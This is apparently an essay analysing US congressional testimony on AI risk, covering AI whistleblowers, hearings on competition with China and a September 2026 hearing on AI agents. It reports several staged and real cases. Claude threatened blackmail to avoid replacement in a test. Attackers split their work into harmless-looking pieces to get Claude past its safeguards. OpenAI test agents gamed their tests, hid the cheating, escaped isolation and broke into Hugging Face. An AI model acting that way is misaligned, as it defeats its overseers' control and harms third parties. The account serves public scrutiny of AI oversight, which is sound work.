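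*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a first-hand account of the hearing from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that whistleblower protection is especially important while regulation lags behind an industry. Regulators need to know what companies are doing before they can write sensible rules, and employees often have that information. If the law protects only reports of illegal conduct, employees may not report practices that Congress has yet to regulate.

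One reasonable objection to broader protection is that a law covering every report of "risk" might also protect people who leaked trade secrets over an ordinary disagreement. A breach of a statute is fairly definite, but an engineer and a manager can honestly disagree about whether a model is too risky to release. The June letter partly addressed this objection by putting anonymous channels ahead of public disclosure. Members of Congress later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

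### What the witnesses had seen, heard and expected

The table sorts the panel's main statements by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Witness | Observed facts | What colleagues believed | Personal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Weak internal security at OpenAI; release dates chosen before the amount of safety work | Many people at OpenAI discussed a similar risk of dangerous AI within about three years | AGI plausible in as little as three years; at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time |
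| Toner | Fragile internal safeguards at OpenAI when money was at stake | Many people at leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three | None; she did not know how long was left |
| Mitchell | Rewards at Google for launching products rather than anticipating harm | Friends at other large technology companies described the same problem | Models will tend to reproduce what is in their training data |
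| Harris | Lobbyists in California weakening bills late in the process | People in the industry saw safety teams as bad for a career | Convincing live deepfakes and personalized election disinformation |

Saunders made the most serious factual claim. He said that while he was at OpenAI, there were "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This disclosure was especially useful because it was specific, it contradicted the company's public assurances, and investigators could have checked it against access records. But Saunders did not say when the weaknesses existed, whether he had reported them or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and no senator asked.

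He also described how safety could lose out in ordinary decisions. OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity", and it was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. The company would tell customers a product would ship by a certain date, then decide how much safety work to do in the time left.

Saunders had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide bad behavior until after release. He wrote that the team "had to figure it out as we went along". Its leaders and many of its main researchers quit after a struggle for resources, and the team no longer existed by the time of the hearing. Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 because he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI".

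Some of Saunders's testimony about OpenAI was not firsthand. He told senators that the company's new o1 model was the first to show steps toward a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI announced o1 a few days before the hearing, seven months after he left. He had not seen the tests from the inside, though his years on the staff may have helped him interpret the finding.

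Saunders's forecast was more cautious than the phrase "as little as three years" might suggest. When Blumenthal asked at the end of the hearing when AI would be as smart as people, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, or by about September 2027, at 10% or more. He added that it would probably take longer. He said that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. This is good evidence that staff took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence for the estimate itself, because colleagues who see the same results and talk every day do not form their opinions independently.

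Toner's main contribution was to report what insiders believed. In *Written testimony*, Toner (2024) said that the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public concerned AGI. Policymakers often treated it as science fiction or marketing, but scientists and engineers at the leading companies considered it "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought it could be incredibly dangerous, and some thought it could lead to human extinction.

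Much of this was already public. Toner quoted Amodei as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, and Altman as saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Toner had spent years talking to researchers and executives in the industry, and her testimony makes it less likely that chief executives say such things to make their products sound powerful.

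Toner was more restrained about what she had seen on OpenAI's board. She had written that her time there taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Later, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a rival Google event, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Toner mentioned her confidentiality obligations, and neither Blumenthal nor Hawley pressed her further.

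Hawley then read Toner part of Altman's testimony from the year before, in which Altman had described extensive testing, outside reviews and robust monitoring before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said OpenAI's activities could accurately be described that way, but added, "The question is how much is enough?" A safety team might help design a product from the beginning, or it might get the product a couple of weeks before launch and have to make it as safe as it could. Either way, the company could truthfully say that it had done safety work.

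This answer makes Toner more credible because she had fallen out with Altman and still passed up the chance Hawley gave her to accuse him of misleading the Senate. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

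Mitchell was interested in foresight, or working out how a technology could affect people before it is released. In 2015, as a researcher at Microsoft, she gave an image-captioning system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system described the scene as great because its training data was disproportionately cheerful. She joined Google the next year hoping to prevent such failures. But "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist", she told senators, and she found that promotions and raises went to people who launched things.

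She responded by turning foresight into something staff could launch. She and her colleagues introduced "model cards", documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. She also recommended that developers fill in a grid, with a system's intended and unintended users and the people it affects on one side, and its intended, unintended and out-of-scope uses on the other.

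Mitchell emphasized present harms, including discrimination, leaks of private data, sexual images made without consent and the loss of journalists' jobs. She thought much the same research would help with both these harms and existential risk. If scientists knew how training data shapes a model's behavior, they could better predict both discrimination and deception. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can produce things with no counterpart in its training data. If it can, careful study of the data would protect people less against new kinds of danger.

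Harris's most striking evidence was about lobbying. After leaving Meta in 2023, he had helped draft two California bills on election deepfakes. He said technology lobbyists, some working through industry groups, would ask legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a requirement optional. Yet almost all the heads of the major AI companies had called for regulation, and he attached some of their statements. He suggested, not very seriously, that the lobbyists might be out of touch with their own chief executives.

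Harris had seen this as an advocate in Sacramento rather than as a Meta employee, and he did not name the companies or the bills they weakened, which senators would have needed to check his account. From his time in the industry, he recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like his because their members could "never show impact" in a performance review. He had also heard of people at at least two of the largest technology companies comparing regulators to a bear that eats the slowest runner, meaning that a company only has to do better on safety than its worst competitor.

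Saunders described release dates at OpenAI, Mitchell described promotions at Google and Harris described performance reviews at Facebook, and all three concluded that employees had more to gain from shipping products than from preventing harm. Their agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, since they had worked at different companies and worried about different dangers. The evidence would be stronger if the panel had included a current employee or a company representative to dispute their accounts.

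### What they asked for

Three of the four requested whistleblower protection in their opening statements, as Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) recorded. Their full requests were these:

- **Toner** wanted transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, covering training data, testing, risk management, internal use and real-world incidents, with reporting rules for advanced systems written into law. She asked for federal research on measuring AI and making it safe, a system of third-party audits with a federal authority to license auditors, whistleblower protection beyond existing law, easier federal hiring of technical experts, and clear rules on liability. She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in as AI advances.
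- **Saunders** wanted a clear point of contact and legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory third-party testing before and after release with shared results, an independent oversight organization, and compulsory transparency. In answer to a question, he supported setting safety requirements in advance that would apply once tests showed that a model had dangerous capabilities.
- **Mitchell** wanted research grants for the study of training data, privacy, content tracing and energy use, and continued money for NIST and the National AI Research Resource. She asked for social impact assessments, documents showing that developers had considered foreseeable harms, evidence of fair performance across protected groups, and disclosure of AI-generated media. She also wanted better support for whistleblowers, auditing standards, stronger data rights for creators, support for metadata that records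 who made a work, and recourse for people whom AI harms.
- **Harris** wanted Congress to pass the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, with licensing and registration of AI companies and their systems, liability for their products, and hard-to-remove markers in AI-generated content. He asked for binding duties rather than voluntary ones, no exemptions for openly released models, better federal pay for technical staff and more money for the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models.

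Only Harris explicitly endorsed licensing AI companies, the most demanding part of the senators' framework. Toner called her own measures "light-touch" and proposed licensing the auditors instead. Mitchell preferred to specify what developers must demonstrate, such as fair results, and let them decide how.

The witnesses also disagreed about AGI. Toner and Saunders organized their testimony around it, but Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" and suggested building models for specific tasks, which would be easier to test and control. Harris, a sociologist by training, had attended conferences run by Stuart Russell's lab. He was unsure what to make of the extinction debate, but found that he and the researchers there agreed on almost every policy.

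They disagreed most sharply about open models. Harris warned that once a company releases a model for anyone to download, "you never get them back". Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts such models, but she testified in a personal capacity. She described degrees of openness, such as requiring users to identify themselves or complete training before they get access. Harris pointed out that Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on data that included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell replied that she had not known this and wanted to follow up, which shows that even an insider in her role can miss a serious problem at her own company.

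### How the senators responded

Seven senators asked questions, compared with the four who spoke in July 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley made the most use of the witnesses' inside knowledge. Hawley spent his whole turn questioning Toner, and Blumenthal asked about whistleblowing and about whether companies rewarded employees for safety.

The other senators mostly pursued subjects they were already working on. Klobuchar asked about payment for journalism and about election deepfakes, and complained that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding up two of her bills. Blackburn wanted a federal privacy law "before we start down the AI path". She also asked whether AI that acts is different from AI that thinks. Toner said agents were still "pretty basic" but that, as far as she knew, all the top companies were developing them.

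Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with the AI Safety Institute before and after release. Toner welcomed it but expected much of the testing to happen in private, so she advised Congress to keep asking the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed.

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, doubted that the government could regulate an industry that understood the technology better than it did. Mitchell answered that agencies could hire experts, though they would be competing with million-dollar pay packages. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked about licensing, "What good is that going to do?" Harris compared licensing to the rules in medicine and law, where people who break the profession's code can lose the right to practice. Kennedy told the witnesses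 that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about" and that he often didn't either.

The senators made few firm commitments, and nobody promised a whistleblower bill that day. Blumenthal hoped that the text of his and Hawley's bill would be available "very, very shortly". Durbin sounded sympathetic to the framework, but Blumenthal said he would not hold Durbin to supporting a bill he had not read. Blumenthal also agreed with Toner that a company's neglect of safety could be harmful without being illegal, and called this "a very important point".

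### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later, OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff was again a matter for Congress. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

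OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in a joint letter published on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate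 interests. The researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, made the strongest case against OpenAI. Days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The company then reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators. The three writers help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, and OpenAI rejects their explanation of the dismissals. But they fairly point out that under a voluntary system a company can decide what outsiders learn.

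Korbak can testify to what managers told him, and investigators could ask those managers whether he is right, but Balesni's claim about OpenAI's motive is an inference. OpenAI has accused the three of breaking rules but has not published evidence that would let anyone judge the accusation. Mitchell described a very similar problem in 2024, when she said that a company can give a reason unrelated to safety for dismissing someone and outsiders cannot check it.

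On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter's 11 sets of questions, which OpenAI was to answer by 13 November. The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

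According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after it checked their personal phones. The three had been using Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, with disappearing messages turned on. The researchers say they never shared confidential OpenAI information outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, although the setting can look like an attempt to hide something. It also erases evidence that could have cleared the three.

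In August, before sending the letter, Casar and dozens of colleagues had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security failures. In a published response, Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released the logs he wanted (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In the October letter, the members raised a more serious omission. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests needed to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply did not mention any of this, so if the account is right, Congress learned an important fact from a newspaper after questioning the company directly.

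None of the three dismissed researchers appears to have testified to Congress by early December 2026. They were not witnesses at the September hearing on rogue agents, where Daniel Kokotajlo was the former OpenAI employee who testified, or at the main AI hearings in December. Their published accounts are unsworn, and OpenAI has not had to answer them under oath. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to seek OpenAI's records and testimony from both sides.

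## Testimony about national security and competition with China

From 2025, witnesses increasingly presented the dangers that Amodei and Bengio had described in 2023 as national security issues. They still warned that AI could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control, but many of the hearings were about how the United States could stay ahead of China. A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee had already taken a similar approach in a September 2023 hearing on advanced technology.

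### New committees and new witnesses

Helen Toner testified on 7 May 2025 at *Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, a hearing of the House Judiciary subcommittee responsible for courts, intellectual property and AI. The next day, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman backed away from the licensing he had proposed in 2023. In June, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee held its own hearing in January 2026, and FDD, one witness's think tank, published his testimony as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

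These committees wanted different expertise than Blumenthal's subcommittee did. Toner had appeared there in 2024 as a former OpenAI board member. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, published by CSET, her research center at Georgetown, she began with her six years of work on AI and national security and mentioned the OpenAI board last. The June panel consisted of Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In April 2026 the select committee held a hearing on China's efforts to steal American AI. The witness list in *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* has three people from policy institutes and nobody from a frontier lab or an AI safety group.

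Several of the witnesses came from Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December. Two weeks later Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, testified before two House Homeland Security subcommittees. The committee had originally asked Dario Amodei to testify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025).

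### The evidence they brought

In 2023 Bengio argued that a capable AI system might resist being turned off, but he had no example. Clark (2025) described one from a staged test in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*. Anthropic had made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and shown it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major lab did similar things in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

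He supported this contrast with tests of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated R1, which refused four. Anthropic's two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards, but the American models still answered about half the questions. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark repeated the figures without pointing out that they contradicted her claim.

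Clark's other results further complicate the contrast. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 beat the newest Claude models on one especially hard group of questions, but the American model was more capable overall. Clark acknowledged in his written answers that the R1 models had no abilities that created "materially new national security risks".

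Graham brought a real incident. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using Claude to break into the computers of governments and companies. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence, partly because the attackers' targets matched known Chinese interests and partly because they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks. The committee published Graham's written statement together with the testimony of his Google counterpart, Hansen (2025). By Graham's account, the attackers:

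- told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing, and split the work into pieces that each looked harmless
- had it search about 30 targets for weaknesses, break in and sort the stolen information by its value
- automated 80 to 90% of the tasks, so that one person could do roughly the work of a team of ten

Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed successes it had not achieved, and a person still had to approve the main steps. Security specialists already knew the methods.

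According to Graham, the group behind the attack used an American model because American models were the best, which allowed Anthropic to detect the group, ban its accounts and warn the victims. If China had enough advanced chips to train equally good models, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." This is a reasonable argument for export controls, but the attack also showed that leading the field offers only partial protection, since the group used the leading technology to break into several targets before Anthropic stopped it.

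By June 2026 the main worry was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. Toner (2026) had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this to American models. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explained to the House Homeland Security Committee that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that if the developer then releases the copy openly, any criminal can use it.

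Meserole also said that the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos "should not have come as a surprise". In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%. These scores support Amodei's 2023 claim that people can roughly predict how AI will improve.

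### What they asked for

The table shows the main requests. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government testing body formerly called the AI Safety Institute.

| Witness | Testing and oversight | China | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, May 2025 | Government monitoring of what frontier labs build; more voluntary cooperation between labs and security officials | Protection of labs' secrets; continued enforcement of chip export controls | None noted |
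| Clark, June 2025 | More money for CAISI to test models, including for behavior like blackmail; later, permanent legal status for it | Tighter chip controls; export limits on some trained models | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; AI assistants for all federal workers |
| Beall, June 2025 | A classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control | A ban on renting restricted chips to China through the cloud; a narrow dialogue if uncontrollable AI seems imminent | Faster military use of AI; a decision on when models are too dangerous to publish |
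| Graham, December 2025 | Permanent legal status for CAISI; disclosure standards for the largest developers | Continued chip controls | Faster sharing of information about attacks; AI tools for defenders |
| Meserole, June 2026 | Harder and more realistic security tests | Action against distillation | Clearer antitrust and export rules for companies that share information |

Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, and his written list consists mostly of general priorities. He was more pointed about antitrust law, telling members that the labs had discussed how to identify distillation but never how to counter it, because they feared that discussing that might be illegal.

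Anthropic's requests had softened since 2023, when Amodei asked for compulsory tests and a ban on releasing models that failed them. Clark asked for a better-funded government tester but described Anthropic's own arrangement with it as voluntary, and stressed that the company kept "full autonomy" over when to release a model. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk AI should need compulsory third-party checks, Clark said it was "too early" and that government and industry first had to agree on the tests, which he thought they should do within a year. Graham likewise wanted "light-touch guardrails". Amodei was still calling for binding rules in June 2026, but the company's witnesses argued much harder for chip controls. Chhabra called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor that could let China catch up, and said this was the one point senators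 should remember.

Toner treated oversight and competition as compatible. LexBlog's *The High Stakes Game of AI Trade Secrets and Congress's Next Move* (2025) reports that Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired her hearing, spoke of a "global AI arms race", and that the discussion weighed company secrets against the "guise of transparency". Toner answered that the government had a critical interest both in protecting the labs' secrets and in knowing what the labs were building, and that it could pursue both at once. She said export controls had been, or at least showed signs of being, "a huge success", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that she also recommended expanding the voluntary sharing of threat intelligence.

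### How members answered

Members of both parties were most receptive to testimony about chips. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the select committee, had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location. Beall said smugglers had taken about 100,000 such chips to China in a year, and he called the bill "absolutely instrumental".

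But by September 2025 the Trump administration had decided to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Clark told the committee in writing that he was very concerned, because the H20's fast memory made it well suited to running advanced models. In December the administration agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. At Graham's hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked whether anyone in the room wanted to defend the decision, and nobody did (Rev, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*).

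Testing and regulation divided members more. Magaziner asked the December panel what rules would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI products, and Royal Hansen of Google replied by describing Google's own security framework. Magaziner returned to the subject in June 2026, two days after the president signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting new models, at a hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Anthropic had warned the government and major companies about Mythos before making it widely available, and Magaziner said that under a voluntary system everyone would be "crossing our fingers" that the next developer did the same. He asked whether vetting should be compulsory. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred the voluntary approach because it would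 get new models to defenders sooner. Meserole said that whoever did the vetting would need CAISI's expertise, but he did not say whether companies should have to take part.

Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired that hearing, asked how Congress could protect the public without hindering "this arms race that essentially is against China". Sandra Joyce of Google called this "the work of our generation" but proposed no specific rule. The senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release.

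### Does restraint hand China the lead?

Ogles's question came up again at the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt in development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", she said. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, mocked "this whole China hypothesis", asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

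The senators left most of the argument unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. A lead in AI is decisive.
3. Safety rules cost speed.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than an accident with American AI.

If all four are true, the United States should reject any safety rule that slows its labs enough to endanger the lead.

Ernst claimed only that China would carry on. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, had said much the same in December 2025: "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going". Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. Gallego objected that the Chinese government has strong reasons of its own to keep AI under control. One reply is that the government may censor a chatbot's politics while doing little to stop it from explaining how to make a pathogen. Clark testified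 that the main safeguard Anthropic could find in DeepSeek's models was training to follow Communist Party doctrine.

Gallego's point is therefore stronger for rogue agents, which would threaten the party's own power, than for weapons or spying, which might serve it. Even then, Beijing might restrict how people use AI agents without slowing the research that makes them more capable.

Ernst was talking about a pause by one country, but Bengio had asked for a treaty in 2023, and Beall suggested talks with Beijing about limits on superintelligence. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva convention for AI. Under an agreement, Americans would not have to trust China to follow their example, but there would have to be a way to check compliance, which Beall said people still had to figure out. Mahnken thought the two countries were "so far from that at this point".

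Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made the boldest case for a decisive lead. He told the select committee that the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. But the American lead is short and hard to keep. Meserole estimated in June 2026 that it had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and he thought distillation was part of the reason. A country seems unlikely to dominate a century with technology that its rival can copy within months.

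A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI begins to do AI research, because each system could help build a better one before the rival caught up. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about this, and Beall called it the "very clear red line in which the danger starts". Clark warned that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its successor. A lead is therefore most likely to be decisive in the situation where these witnesses thought people were most likely to lose control.

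Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars, and that so far Anthropic saw no tradeoff in AI. Johnson then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and Mahnken replied, "Absolutely".

Clark's answer is hard to reconcile with his company's earlier testimony. In 2023 Amodei wrote that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Later in the 2025 hearing, Clark told Khanna that there was a challenge in "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". Seat belts are also an awkward example because federal law has required them in new American cars since the 1960s. Car buyers want to survive a crash themselves, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted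 attack may not be the developer's customers.

Some safety rules slow AI development more than others. Graham wrote that voluntary government testing let Anthropic release models faster and with more confidence, whereas a pause slows development by definition. Beall pointed out that relative speed matters in a race, so the United States could accept some delay at home if it also slowed China. He expected sensible federal rules to prevent a harsher reaction after an accident, like the one he thought nuclear power had faced. Accepting some delay while slowing China is probably the best way to reconcile chip controls with safety rules, but it works only if the controls remain effective and the labs use the extra time for safety.

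Lawmakers and witnesses also weighed the risk of losing the lead against the risk of an accident. Moolenaar described a choice between "freedom or digital tyranny", and Clark argued that AI from authoritarian countries would inevitably carry their values. In an exchange with Hawley reported by CSET, Toner said she wanted American AI to stay ahead of China's, but that as things stood the winner of any race between them "is the AI". Staying ahead would not benefit the United States if nobody could control the AI it had built.

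Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and Chinese dominance quite likely could still reasonably prefer to race. But a country that falls behind may catch up, as China has been doing, while Bengio warned in 2023 that the first failure of a powerful enough system might be irreparable. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the 2025 panel whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone. She had run out of time, so she requested written replies. Clark's published answers address questions from Moulton and Stevens but not hers.

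Even if Ernst was right about China in September 2026, that was a weak argument against most of what the witnesses wanted. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for example, recommended independent evaluations, closer monitoring and models whose reasoning people can read. To show that such measures would give China the lead, Ernst would have needed evidence that they would cause long delays. Peters assumed that they might cause such delays, and Gallego disputed only what China would do.

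### What the framing gained and what it risked

Presenting AI as a security problem won the attention of Republicans who might have ignored a hearing on regulation. In July 2023 only Blumenthal asked the witnesses directly about AI escaping control. In June 2025 Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment. Clark told him not to, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers could build such "sleeper agents" and that they were very hard to detect. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn replied. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. In the newsletter post *Congress Asks Better Questions*,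 thezvi called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but also complained of an obsession with beating China.

Export controls gained broad support in the committees but less in government policy. Magaziner said in June 2026 that for more than a year he had asked every cybersecurity panel whether selling advanced chips to China was a good idea, and that no witness had said yes. A Republican-led bill to stop the sales had passed in committee but had not reached the House floor.

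Witnesses who warned about dangerous AI risked giving members a reason to want it built faster. Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then said, "We have got to win", and asked where to put the data centers. Torres compared the race to the Manhattan Project and asked for more clean energy. Moran thought American innovators could win if the government would "get out of the way".

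The witnesses had encouraged this reading. In a single statement, Beall called for "deregulation and acceleration" and warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. When Moran asked Clark for the most important thing the country was failing to do to win the race, Clark named electric power. He then asked to add two more, and put computing power second and the government's ability to set standards and check safety third.

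## Testimony after an incident: the September 2026 Senate hearing on rogue AI agents

On 30 September 2026, five witnesses testified before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee about the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. When witnesses testify about a real incident, members have to work out what it shows about other AI systems and who should answer for it, whereas in July 2023 they had to ask whether the danger existed.

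The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Chris Painter of METR; Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher; Marius Hobbhahn, whose organization Apollo Research studies deception by AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial computer systems. A photograph in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) shows all five taking the oath. Painter knew the most about the breach because METR had helped investigate it.

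### What happened in July

Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. Ten days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems on their own from beginning to end. Toner (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it marked a turning point.

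Painter described the scale of the incident to senators. Liu reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, says OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

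About 12% of the agents joined the board, and more than half of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the other 8,800 may never have come across the board, so their absence doesn't show that they refused to join.

Painter said the agents had first found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the attack as "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Their attempt to hide the cheating from the people running the test makes the incident much harder to dismiss as a test that worked too well. If a model had only hacked the wrong target after OpenAI asked it to hack things, it might just have been following its instructions too eagerly.

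### What the investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on the investigation in July and August and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. OpenAI did not pay them. It had no legal duty to let them in or to publish its own account of the breach, but it did both.

The three researchers had only six days, and to read every message and file, each would have had to get through nearly 4,000 a day. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that METR could investigate only one incident. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death but refusing to discuss the other dinosaur escapes.

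Senator Hawley had made a similar complaint earlier in September, writing that OpenAI "redacted many important details" from its report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). These descriptions could both be accurate, since a report can be detailed about one incident and leave out the others.

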